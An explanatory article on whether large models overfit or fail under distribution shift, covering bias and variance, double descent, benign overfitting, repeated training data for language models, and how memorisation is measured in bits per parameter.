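# Model size, memorisation and robustness: when very large models fail to generalise to new conditions

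## What do overfitting, memorisation and robustness mean for a model with billions of parameters?

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer compares the model's outputs with known answers, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. Engineers usually state a model's size as its number of parameters. A straight line has two parameters. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a textbook by Hardt and Recht (2021), discusses an image classifier with 1,649,402. Large language models, which produce text by predicting one fragment after another, have billions.

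Whether a model's size itself causes it to fail under new conditions is an open question. A common worry is that a model with billions of parameters could store its training examples without learning the patterns behind them, and would then fail as soon as conditions changed. This worry has a respectable origin in statistics, but small models fail under new conditions too, and the cause may be the data, the training objective or the kind of change. The question is hard to answer partly because "overfitting" and "robustness" each have several meanings.

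### Ten points and a curve

Suppose a laboratory hangs ten weights, from 1 to 10 kilograms, on a spring that stretches 10 millimetres per kilogram. Each reading has a random error of about 1 millimetre. The task is to use a polynomial to predict the stretch for an untested weight. A polynomial of degree *d* has *d* + 1 parameters, and training sets them to minimise the training loss, which is the average squared difference between the polynomial's predictions and the ten readings.

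| Degree | Parameters | Typical miss on the ten readings | Typical miss at 1.5 kg | Typical miss at 11 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (flat line) | 1 | 29 mm | 40 mm | 55 mm |
| 1 (straight line) | 2 | 0.9 mm | 0.5 mm | 0.7 mm |
| 3 | 4 | 0.8 mm | 0.6 mm | 1.9 mm |
| 9 | 10 | 0 mm | 6 mm | 430 mm |

The ninth-degree curve has as many parameters as there are readings, so it passes through every one of them, including their measurement errors. Statisticians call this interpolation, and they call a model overparameterised when it has enough parameters to do it. A curve that goes through ten slightly wrong points has to bend, and the bends cause the largest errors near the ends of the range and beyond them. At 11 kilograms, one step past the data, an error of 1 millimetre in the readings becomes an error of 430 millimetres in the curve. The traditional remedy, described in *something that bothers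 me about deep neural nets* (Cook, 2017), is to limit the number of parameters, for example by fitting a straight line to 100 data points instead of a 99-degree polynomial.

Test error is the average miss on examples that played no part in training. Hardt and Recht define the generalisation gap as the difference between a model's expected error on unseen examples, R, and its error on the training sample, R_S. This gives an identity that is trivial and useful:

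R = R_S + generalisation gap

Training can often push R_S close to zero, and the gap between R_S and R then accounts for nearly all of R. Computing R exactly would require every example the source could produce, so researchers estimate it on a held-out test set.

### The classical expectation

In the two right-hand columns of the table the error falls and then rises as parameters accumulate. Textbooks draw this as a U-shaped curve, with underfitting on the left and overfitting on the right, and explain it by bias and variance. Imagine the laboratory repeating its ten measurements many times and fitting a new curve each time. Bias is the distance between the average of all those curves and the truth. Variance measures how widely the individual curves scatter around their average. For squared error, the expected test error splits exactly:

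expected test error = bias² + variance + irreducible noise

At 11 kilograms the flat line's error is almost all bias. The ninth-degree curve has no bias there and enormous variance.

*On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (Neal, 2019) traces the tradeoff to statistics in 1952 and its influence on machine learning to a 1992 paper by Geman and colleagues, who wrote that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance". Learning theory seemed to support this view, because theorists had proved upper limits on test error that rise with a model's complexity, and for many models the standard measure of complexity grows roughly in step with the number of parameters.

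Neither argument shows that a bigger network must do worse, as Neal points out. Both terms in the formula's sum can fall together, and an upper limit on error does not determine the actual error. Even the 1992 experiments gave mixed results. Two smoothing methods produced clean U-shaped curves on handwritten digits, but in the neural networks variance fell over roughly the last two thirds of the size range. Geman and colleagues attributed this to convergence problems and perhaps to stopping training early. Variance also depends on the amount of data. *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (2020) models it as σ²/n for n training examples, so quadrupling the data cuts the variance to a quarter.

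Parameter count is a rough guide to how wildly a fitted curve will bend. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) adds a penalty to the training loss that grows with the order of each coefficient, so a large x⁹ term is penalised far more than a large x term. With that penalty, a polynomial of very high degree stays close to a straight line when the data lie on one, and bends only where fitting the data requires it. Wilson compared second-degree, fifteenth-degree and penalised fifteenth-degree polynomials on three problems of differing complexity, and the penalised version matched or beat the others at every training-set size. He argues that large neural networks have a similar built-in bias towards simple solutions. Their test error often departs from the U-shaped curve. In some experiments it falls, rises and falls again as parameters are added, a pattern that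 Windows on Theory's *Deep Double Descent* (2019) reports for image classification and translation.

Memorisation means storing information about particular training examples, as opposed to patterns that hold for the whole source. Hardt and Recht recount an experiment showing that large networks can do this. The experiment assigns random labels to 50,000 training images in ten classes, then trains a standard network on them in the usual way. Training loss still goes to zero, but test error goes to 90%, the rate expected from random guessing. Random labels contain no pattern, so the network can only have stored the examples one by one. With the true labels, the same architecture also reached 100% accuracy on its training images, but it classified between 86% and 89% of new images correctly. A perfect fit to the training set therefore doesn't show whether a model has learned anything general,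 and finding out how much it has stored takes other measurements.

Whether the network trained on the true labels overfits depends on the definition. *What is overfitting?* (2021) distinguishes two concepts that the literature often conflates. Under the first, a model overfits when its training error and test error are far apart, and this network arguably does, with a gap of 11 to 14 percentage points. Under the second, a model overfits when a simpler one would have generalised better in the same setting. The gap cannot establish this, so someone would have to train a simpler network and compare the two test errors.

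### When the source of the data changes

Everything so far, apart from the 11-kilogram weight, concerns new examples from the same source as the training data. Researchers call these examples in-distribution, and call examples from a different source out-of-distribution. Distribution shift is the difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Here p stands for the probabilities in the training data, q for those in later use, x for the input and y for the correct answer.

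In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and answer stays the same, so q(x) differs from p(x) while q(y|x) = p(y|x). *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) gives the example of a traffic-signal controller whose input is the number of vehicles in each lane. When traffic volumes change, the controller receives counts unlike those it trained on.

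Label shift, also called prior probability shift, is a change in how often each answer occurs. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines it as a change in p(y) with p(x|y) held fixed. Medical diagnosis fits this definition because, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* notes, diseases cause symptoms. During an influenza outbreak, many more patients have influenza, but each case looks much as it did before. A model that learned its base rates when influenza was rare will miss too many cases.

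In concept shift, the relation between inputs and outputs changes, so that q(y|x) differs from p(y|x). At a road junction, for example, the same lane counts may now precede a quite different build-up of traffic over the next few minutes. No model of any size can be safe against every change of this kind, a point that *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) makes about learning from data in general. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes the extreme case, a yes-or-no task in which the probabilities of the two answers are swapped. A classifier that was always right then becomes always wrong, however many parameters it has.

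The last kind of shift is a change in subgroup shares, where later data contain the same groups as the training data but in different proportions. TIMIT, an early speech dataset described by Hardt and Recht, has 630 speakers, 70% of them men. A recogniser trained on TIMIT would face this shift if it were used in a telephone service whose callers are half women. Average accuracy can hide poor performance on one group, so *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic shifts, typically scores a model by its worst result across groups. When stated as an error rate, this score is called worst-group error. *WILDS* also covers the harder case where the test groups are entirely new, such as molecules built on a chemical scaffold absent from training.

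### Three failures with one name

People use "overfitting" for at least three different failures. One is fitting noise, as in the spring example, which means that the model has learned accidental features of its training sample. The evidence is a gap between its error on that sample and on held-out data from the same source. Schmidt (2023), in *Testing for Overfitting*, describes the usual safeguard of measuring error on a holdout set during training, and stopping or issuing a warning when that error starts to rise.

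A model can pass that check and still depend on a cue that will stop being predictive. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a blood test for a disease. A classifier could separate the sick volunteers from the healthy ones almost perfectly, because the two groups also differed in age, diet, hormone levels and alcohol consumption. Held-out samples from the same volunteers would have confirmed the result, since they contained the same misleading differences (called spurious features). Only data from another source, in which the cue does not track the disease, can expose the failure.

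Dataset builders sometimes remove that evidence without intending to. The American standards institute NIST collected handwritten digits from two thousand Census Bureau employees for training and from five hundred high school students for testing. According to Hardt and Recht, the makers of MNIST, a widely used digit benchmark, shuffled the two sources together before splitting them into training and test sets. The test therefore no longer showed whether a model could read a new population's handwriting, because the training and test digits came from the same mixture.

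The remaining failure is tuning to a known test, which doesn't require a large model. Hardt and Recht describe a way to do it by generating k random classifiers for a yes-or-no task, scoring each on the same n test examples, and taking a majority vote of those that score above 50%. The combined classifier tends to score above 50% on that test set, by a margin that grows in proportion to √(k/n), while its accuracy on new examples remains 50%. Developers who consult one test set hundreds of times as they adjust their models risk a milder version of this. They can check for it with a test set that nobody has seen.

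Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, ran this check on image classifiers. They rebuilt the test sets of two much-used benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the first and 11 to 14 on the second. With S for the old test set, S′ for the new one, D and D′ for the distributions behind them, and L for the error rate, they split the change into three parts:

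L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

The first term is the effect of tuning to the old test, the second is distribution shift, and the third is sampling luck. With 10,000 test images, luck could account for only about one percentage point. The other two are hard to separate for a single model, so Recht and colleagues compared models from a decade of research. Later models had more opportunity to adapt to the old test, so if tuning were the main cause of the drop, their gains should have been smaller on the new test than on the old one. Instead, each point gained on the old CIFAR-10 test brought about 1.7 points on the new one, and each point on ImageNet brought about 1.1. The best CIFAR-10 model lost 2.9 points, while a much older method lost 12.5. When the new ImageNet test contained only the easiest candidate images, models scored almost the same as on the original test.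 A small distribution shift towards slightly harder images therefore explains the drop better than tuning does.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found a similar result in more than one hundred Kaggle competitions, where entrants tune their models against a public ranking and a separate test, used only once, decides the winner. The two rankings showed little sign of substantial overfitting. This is reassuring about repeated use of a test set, but less so about language models, because their training text may contain the test questions.

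### Small nudges and changed worlds

"Robustness" also has two meanings. In the first sense, a model is robust if small changes to its input barely change its output. Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), who work in model risk management at the bank Wells Fargo, measure this in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations* by adding small random amounts to each input, scaled to that variable's normal spread, and recording how far the predictions shift. Security researchers study what happens when an attacker picks the small change that does the most harm. In the second sense, a model is robust if it stays accurate under distribution shift. Prakash R and colleagues treat shifts in inputs, in answers and in the relation between them as separate hard problems, and doubt that any one model could withstand them all.

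The spring example shows how the two senses differ. If we add 50 grams to a 5-kilogram weight, the straight line's prediction moves by half a millimetre, as it should. If we swap in a softer spring, every prediction is wrong, though the line is as stable as before. The flat line is useless, even though its prediction never changes when the weight does.

None of these definitions makes the parameter count a cause of failure. More parameters might still contribute to it, because they allow more variance, at least in the classical account, and provide more room to store examples. But Hardt and Recht find no evidence that highly overparameterised models fail to generalise, and report that larger ones often predict unseen data better. They mean data from the same source, however, and they see no good reason to expect a model to do well on data from elsewhere. To test whether size causes failure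 under new conditions, a researcher would have to compare models that differ in parameter count but share their training data, their objective and the shift they face. Such comparisons are hard to find because developers usually train larger models on more data.

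## Does adding parameters make a model overfit?

In many experiments that compare models differing only in size, trained and tested on data from a single source, test error peaks near the size at which the model can just fit its training data, then falls again at larger sizes. A model near that size overfits, in the sense that a simpler one would have generalised better, but a much larger model often doesn't, even though it has fitted the same noise in the training data.

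### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named this pattern double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. In their main experiment, they trained a classifier on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. The classifier passes each image through N fixed random wave functions, and training sets only the weights that combine the results, so N serves as the model's size. Test error followed the textbook U while N was far below 10,000. It peaked at N = 10,000, the smallest size at which the classifier could fit every training digit, and at that size the classifier had no predictive ability. As N grew further, test error fell below the bottom of the U.

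Belkin and colleagues found the same shape in small neural networks and in random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees. The networks had ten outputs and were trained on 4,000 digits. Their test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters (roughly 50 hidden units), or one parameter for each output on each training example. For the forests, Belkin and colleagues measured size by the number of leaves on a tree until a tree could fit every example, and then by the number of trees. The choice of measure matters because, as *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out, double descent appears when researchers track complexity by parameter count, which may be a poor measure of it in non-linear models.

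Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for the pattern in networks closer to those in practical use. They trained progressively wider image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, and did the same with translation models. They trained every model for a long, fixed time, and in some runs they gave a share of the training images wrong labels. On CIFAR-10 with the original labels, the test error of one standard classifier levelled off around the interpolation point, but it peaked there when they added wrong labels. On CIFAR-100 and in translation, a peak appeared without added noise.

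To predict where test error peaks, Nakkiran and colleagues defined a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of training examples it can fit with close to zero error. They expect the peak when this number is about equal to the number of examples in use. Effective complexity depends on training time as well as parameter count, because longer training lets a model fit more examples. In a large classifier trained on noisy labels, test error fell, rose and fell again during a single training run. More data can also raise test error. At some sizes, a translation model trained on 18,000 samples did worse than one trained on 4,000, because the larger dataset had moved the interpolation point up to the model's size. The hypothesis is still informal, since Nakkiran and colleagues chose their cut-off for "close to zero" by rule of thumb and could not say in advance how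 wide the affected range around the peak would be.

*Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) offers a rival explanation for the rise and fall during training, attributing it to several bias-variance tradeoffs that occur at different times and add up. It finds the pattern in underparameterised models as well as overparameterised ones. On either explanation, when training stops matters as much as model size. Nakkiran and colleagues report that most of their peaks disappear if training stops at the best moment, although they found at least one exception, a CIFAR-100 classifier trained without label noise.

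### A case with an exact answer

Double descent is older than deep learning. Wilson traces it back three decades and shows it in both a linear model and a neural network. Linear regression is the most useful case to study because it has an exact formula.

Suppose that each answer y is a weighted sum of p inputs plus noise. The inputs are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, the noise has variance s², and b² is the sum of the squares of the true coefficients. Least squares estimates the coefficients from n examples. When p exceeds n, many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly, and the procedure takes the set whose squares have the smallest sum (the minimum-norm solution). Excess error is the expected squared error on a new example, beyond the noise that no model could predict:

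excess error = s²p / (n − p − 1), when p < n − 1

excess error = b²(1 − n/p) + s²n / (p − n − 1), when p > n + 1

For values of p between these ranges the expected error is infinite. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, proved a more general version for any finite n and p, while Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, derived the limit for large n and p without assuming a normal distribution. With n = 100, s² = 1 and b² = 5, the formula gives these values:

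| Parameters p | Error from missed signal | Error from fitted noise | Excess error | Sum of squares of fitted coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 90 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| 110 | 0.5 | 11.1 | 11.6 | 15.7 |
| 200 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 0.6 |

The peak comes from the noise. At p = 100 only one set of coefficients fits the 100 examples, and it has to reproduce every error in them. Some combination of inputs almost always hardly varies across 100 random examples. If that combination varies by only 0.01 across the training set, the model needs a coefficient of 100 to account for an error of 1. In new examples the same combination varies by about 1, so the predictions are wrong by about 100.

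A model with more parameters than training examples can spread the same noise over more, smaller coefficients. According to Hastie and colleagues, test error falls a second time because each added input gives the model another way to reach the same training answers. This lowers the smallest sum of squared coefficients that fits the training data and, with it, the variance.

However, the model recovers less of the signal as p grows past 100. A hundred examples carry information about only 100 of the p directions in coefficient space, and the minimum-norm solution is zero in all the others. It therefore recovers a fraction n/p of the signal, and at p = 1,000 it misses nine tenths. A model that always predicted zero would have an excess error of 5, and the model with 1,000 parameters improves on that by only 0.4. The lowest error to the right of the peak is about 3.5, near p = 180, more than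 three times the error at p = 50.

Error can still reach its lowest point in the second fall. In the table the model always includes every relevant input, so the rows describe different problems, with the same amount of signal spread over more inputs each time. Belkin, Hsu and Xu also analysed one fixed problem with 100 relevant inputs, of which the model uses a random selection. Their illustration has 40 examples, b² = 1 and s² = 0.04. The excess error is 1.0 with no inputs, above 25 with 38 of them, and 0.63 with all 100, the lowest value on the curve. Small models do badly here because they leave out inputs that matter. An analyst who knew which inputs mattered most could instead add them in that order. If the squared coefficients shrink as 1/j² down the list, the same theorem gives a minimum at about 14 inputs, with an excess error of 0.08.

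Hastie and colleagues also studied a setup that they think is closer to neural networks. Each input is a noisy reading of a few hidden variables, and the answer depends on those variables. Every extra input then adds information about the same variables. For natural settings, the error keeps falling past the peak and is lowest in the limit of infinitely many parameters. So whether a bigger model has lower error in a regression problem depends on how the signal is distributed among the inputs.

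### Which interpolating solution training finds

These results depend on picking a good solution out of infinitely many. Take a single training example with two inputs, both equal to 1, and the answer 10. The coefficients (5, 5) fit it exactly, as do (10, 0) and (1,000, −990). For a new example with inputs 1 and 0, these three solutions predict 5, 10 and 1,000.

Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains most models, finds (5, 5) if it starts from zero. Each step changes the two coefficients in proportion to their inputs, which are equal, so the coefficients grow together. Hastie and colleagues give the general proof. Every step adds a combination of the training inputs to the coefficients, so the coefficients remain such a combination, and the minimum-norm solution is the only exact fit with that form. The proof assumes that training starts from zero and that the steps are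 not too large. Researchers call this effect implicit regularisation, because it restrains the model even though the training loss contains no penalty.

Curve fitting shows the effect. Belkin and colleagues fitted ten points with models built from 40 and then 4,000 random bent lines. Both models passed through every point, but the larger one looked smoother, and the size of its coefficients (after scaling for their number) was 159, compared with 695 for the smaller one. Windows on Theory describes a polynomial of degree 1,000, fitted by gradient descent, that also passed through every point in its set and stayed close to the true curve between them. The ninth-degree polynomial fitted to ten spring readings swings so wildly because it has exactly ten parameters, which leaves only one solution that passes through all ten points.

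Ridge regression makes the restraint explicit by adding a constant times the sum of the squared coefficients to the loss. The minimum-norm solution is the limit as that constant shrinks to zero, but it still behaves as if it were penalised. In the example with independent inputs, the minimum-norm solution, averaged over many training sets, shrinks the true coefficients to n/p of their size. A ridge penalty of p/n − 1 would shrink them by the same amount if the data were unlimited. For n = 100, this effective penalty is 0.1 at p = 110, 1 at p = 200 and 9 at p = 1,000. It is too weak near the peak to suppress the noise, and at 1,000 parameters it is strong enough to remove most of the signal. Physicists call the replacement of a nominal constant by an effective one renormalisation, and *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) applies that idea to regression.

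If the peak comes from too weak a penalty, a better penalty should remove it. Hastie and colleagues show that, with independent inputs, a well-tuned ridge penalty gives a lower error than the minimum-norm solution at every ratio of parameters to examples. Belkin, Hsu and Xu note that the error curve then loses its double-descent shape.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to neural networks. Very wide networks whose parameters barely move during training behave almost like linear models, and gradient descent then finds a minimum-norm solution. Ordinary networks also learn which features to compute from their inputs, and Hastie and colleagues warn that this could change the behaviour significantly. Wilson offers some indirect support, observing that during the second fall, larger networks can be more compressible than smaller ones that fit the training data about equally well.

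### When fitting noise does little harm

Benign overfitting is the interpolation of noisy data without much harm to in-distribution test error. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, proved when the minimum-norm solution achieves it. The answer depends on how the inputs vary. Let λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ and so on be the variances of the inputs along their main directions of variation, from largest to smallest. For the directions after the k-th, the proof uses two effective counts:

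r_k = (sum of λᵢ for i > k) / λ_(k+1)

R_k = (sum of λᵢ for i > k)² / (sum of λᵢ² for i > k)

If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both formulas simply give their number. Now let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. The excess error from fitted noise is then, up to constant factors:

s² (k*/n + n/R_k*)

This is small when the inputs have few strong directions compared with n and very many weak ones. Recovering the signal also requires r_0, the effective count for all directions, to be small compared with n. Independent inputs of equal variance do not meet this condition, because r_0 then equals p. This agrees with the table, where at 1,000 parameters the noise does almost no harm but most of the signal is lost.

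Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, ten directions with variance 1, and 100,000 directions with variance 0.0001. Ignoring constant factors, the noise contributes s² × (10/1,000 + 1,000/100,000) to the error on new examples, or 2% of its own variance. The contribution is this small because the model can store most of the noise in the weak directions. Each training example has a faint random pattern across those directions, and any two patterns hardly overlap. The model can therefore fit the noise in one example's answer by adding a little of that example's pattern to its coefficients. A new example has a different pattern, so the noise stored in the weak directions moves its prediction by a total of only about a tenth of the noise's typical size.

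That protection lasts only while the data come from the same source. Under a covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the true relation does not, the fitted noise can become harmful. For example, if later inputs had a hundred times the variance along the weak directions, the fitted noise would move predictions ten times as far, or by as much as the original noise. Neither the training error nor a test on data from the same source would have revealed this risk.

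Benign overfitting requires demanding conditions even when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Bartlett and colleagues show that with infinitely many directions, whose variances stay fixed as the sample grows, the kth largest variance must shrink at almost exactly one rate, a little faster than 1/k. Many more patterns of variance allow benign overfitting when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the sample. Their theorem also assumes that the linear model is correct. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) drops that assumption and finds that benign overfitting then generally fails in linear regression. Bartlett and colleagues state that their results do not apply directly to deep networks, because even the near-linear approximation for very wide networks violates an assumption of the proof.

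### Language models and repeated text

Large language models usually train under different conditions from the models above. Their training text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the loss is higher when the model gives less probability to the token that actually comes next. If training goes through the corpus only once, every passage is new to the model, apart from duplicates. The loss on each passage, measured before the model trains on it, is therefore an estimate of the in-distribution test loss, so little gap can develop between them.

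The high ratio of data to parameters also makes overfitting less likely. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) describes two common practices. Chinchilla scaling uses about 20 training tokens per parameter, and developers who want a small model that is cheap to run may use about 2,000. At either ratio, a model has far too few parameters to fit every token exactly, whatever the precise number of bits each parameter can store. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* reports that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, and suggests that early stopping and related training choices may be the reason.

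A model can overfit even when it sees its training data only once. Kim and colleagues cite single-pass experiments from 2020 in which adding parameters eventually raised the loss for a fixed amount of data. But the classical overfitting problem returns in full when developers run short of text and train on the same text repeatedly. They have reason to do this because, by the estimates Kim and colleagues use, training compute grows fourfold each year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3%.

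Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found from a large set of controlled experiments that repeating data helps, despite earlier advice against it, but that each further repetition helps less than the last. They fitted a formula to this decline, and Kim and colleagues object that under it, loss can only fall as repetitions accumulate. When Kim and colleagues trained a model of 300 million parameters repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens, its loss on held-out text fell at first and then rose. Muennighoff and colleagues had also seen such runs, but left most of them out when they fitted the formula. The dispute is therefore about extreme repetition. The two teams agree on moderate repetition, since Kim and colleagues' best single models go through their data eight or sixteen times.

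Adding parameters did not solve the problem under standard settings. Kim and colleagues trained models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters on those 200 million tokens, and tuned the number of repetitions for each size. The largest model did worse than the 600-million-parameter model, and a tenfold increase in size lowered the loss by less than 0.1.

They then tuned weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step and plays much the same role as a ridge penalty. The usual setting is 0.1. The best settings turned out to be 0.8 for the smallest model, 1.6 for the next, and 3.2 for the two largest. With these settings, loss fell steadily as parameters increased, up to 1.4 billion, or seven parameters for every token of distinct text. With N for the number of parameters in billions, the curve they fitted is:

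loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

The same data and model sizes led to overfitting under one training recipe and steady improvement under another, as ridge regression theory also predicts. The limit of 3.43 for an infinitely large model is extrapolated from only four sizes, but repeating the estimate with three random starting points changed the limits by no more than 0.02.

Averaging several models worked better than enlarging one. When Kim and colleagues combined three independently trained models of 300 million parameters each, the loss on held-out text from the same web source as the training data fell below 3.43, the best value they predict for a single model of any size. Averaging cancels errors that differ between training runs, so the gain is consistent with much of the remaining error being variance. Nakkiran and colleagues had likewise found that averaging helps most near the double-descent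 peak. Kim and colleagues favour a different explanation, that each model learns only some of the useful features in the data and the group covers more of them. Their best group also beat the best model trained without the extra weight decay by 9% on average on three standard question benchmarks. They did not test whether the gains survive a deliberate change in the kind of text.

They then trained one new model of 300 million parameters to imitate a group of eight models. It kept 83% of the group's advantage over the best ordinary model of that size, and its loss was also below the 3.43 predicted for a single model with unlimited parameters.

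## How much do larger models memorise, and how is it measured?

A language model can reproduce particular passages from its training data even when its average loss on that data is almost the same as on new text, because the average covers so many passages that a few thousand memorised ones hardly change it. To find them, researchers use several definitions of memorisation that apply to single passages. Under most of these definitions, larger models memorise more when everything else stays the same, but the training data and the training procedure can matter as much as size.

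### Continuation, omission and compression

The most common test checks whether a model continues a training passage word for word. A researcher gives the model the opening of the passage, called the prefix, and compares its output with the true continuation. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, use 32 tokens for each part, while Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, use 50. In the usual version the model produces its most probable token at every step, so the result is a plain yes or no. But models in everyday use normally pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. Cooper and colleagues therefore calculate the chance that the model produces exactly the right 50 tokens, by multiplying the probabilities of each correct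 token in turn:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If every correct token has a probability of 90%, p is about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted when p is at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand attempts. To reach this threshold, the model has to give the correct tokens a probability of about 87% on average.

A model can pass this test without having memorised the passage. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training passage that states the value of 2¹⁰⁰. A model may produce the right digits because it can do the arithmetic. A model can also fail an exact-match test on a passage that it has stored with one word changed.

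Counterfactual memorisation deals with the arithmetic problem by comparing two models, one trained with a given passage and one trained without it. If both predict the passage equally well, the model didn't need to see it. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, score the difference as a fraction:

counterfactual memorisation = (loss without the passage − loss with it) / loss without it

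A passage with a loss of 2.0 in the model that never saw it and 0.5 in the model that did would score 0.75. Calculating this score takes a lot of computation because each passage needs its own training run. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, approximate it with less computation. They split the data in half, train one model on each half, and compare the two models' predictions for every passage. Ghosh and colleagues also propose a stricter score, contextual memorisation, which compares the trained model's loss with the lowest loss that the model that never saw the passage reaches at any point in its training. That lowest loss is their estimate of how well a model could predict the passage from general knowledge of the language.

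Compression measures memorisation as an amount of information. If someone can encode a passage in fewer bits with the model than with general knowledge of the language alone, the number of bits saved is the amount the model has memorised.

These measures can give contradictory results for the same model. Ghosh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on strings generated by artificial grammars, so they knew every rule behind the data and how often each string should occur. They tracked a common string, a less common one and a rare one. When a string counted as memorised once its loss fell below a fixed threshold of 0.2, the model memorised the common string after 6 passes through the data and the other two after 10 and 12. The counterfactual and contextual scores gave the reverse order. A common string shares more of its grammar rules with the rest of the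 data, so a model that never saw it can already predict it well, and a model trained on it takes longer to do better than that.

The measures also gave different amounts of memorisation. At the point where the model predicted new strings best, the fixed threshold showed no memorisation in a language with very unpredictable strings and nearly total memorisation in a more predictable one. The other two scores showed memorisation of nearly every string in the unpredictable language and a sizeable share in the predictable one. When Ghosh and colleagues enlarged the training set from 16 strings to 1,024, measured memorisation rose under the fixed threshold and fell under the other two scores.

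The right measure depends on the reason for asking. A publisher or a patient cares whether a model will output a text, whatever the mechanism, and the continuation test measures that directly. The counterfactual and compression measures are better suited to testing whether a large model stores examples instead of learning patterns. However, most of the evidence on very large models comes from continuation tests, because few people can afford to retrain such a model even once.

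### How many bits fit in a parameter?

Morris and colleagues used compression to estimate how much a model can store in total. They divide what a model knows about a passage into two parts. Generalisation is information about the source that produced the data, such as grammar and arithmetic. Unintended memorisation is information about the particular training set. To separate them, they use a reference model that stands in for general knowledge of the source:

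unintended memorisation = bits needed with the reference model − bits needed with both models

In theory, the number of bits needed is the length of the shortest possible description of the passage, which no program can compute in general. Morris and colleagues instead estimate it from the probability a model gives the passage, because arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, writes a passage of probability p in about −log₂ p bits. When both the reference model and the trained model are available, they use whichever gives the passage the higher probability. If the reference model gives a passage a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰ and the trained model gives it 2⁻⁵⁰, the passage takes about 200 bits with the reference model alone and 50 with both, so the trained model has memorised about 150 bits. A reference model that can calculate 2¹⁰⁰ also gives the answer a high probability, so the difference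 there is close to zero.

Morris and colleagues then ruled out generalisation by training on random data. Each training example was a sequence of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so each sequence contained 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits. As with the randomly labelled images, a model could lower the loss only by storing the examples. They trained models of about 100,000 to 20 million parameters for a million steps on datasets of increasing size. The models memorised the smaller datasets completely. On larger ones, the total number of memorised bits levelled off, and the researchers took each model's highest total as its capacity.

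Capacity rose roughly in proportion to parameter count, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Most of the models stored each parameter as a 16-bit number, and their capacities ranged from 2.9 to 3.9 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits held no training data.

Because a model's capacity is fixed, each example gets a smaller share of it as the dataset grows. One model with 6.86 million parameters had a capacity of about 25 million bits, enough to store about 36,000 random sequences of 704 bits each in full. With a million sequences, it could store at most 25 bits of each, on average.

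Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with web text, where a model can also learn general patterns. Memorisation per passage increased with parameter count and decreased with the size of the training set. Double descent occurred as the information in the training set passed the model's capacity. This was about where Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted, but Morris and colleagues could measure both quantities in bits. They suggest that a model without room to store passages separately has to share information between them, which produces generalisation. The random-data experiment establishes the capacity limit, but this explanation of generalisation on text is still a hypothesis.

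They also tested membership inference, which means inferring from a model's loss whether a passage was in its training data. From their small models they derived a formula for how well this works at a given ratio of capacity to data. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the formula predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 on three dataset sizes, and the measured scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96, where 0.5 is chance. For models trained on a hundred or more tokens per parameter, the formula predicts that membership inference fails for the average passage.

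### From bits to gigabytes

As an example of a modern model, Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, which they put at around 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity would be:

8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 gigabytes

This is about a two-thousandth of 7 terabytes. The calculation depends on the rate holding in a model 400 times larger than any that was filled with random data, but even if the rate were far off, the model could store only a small fraction of its training text.

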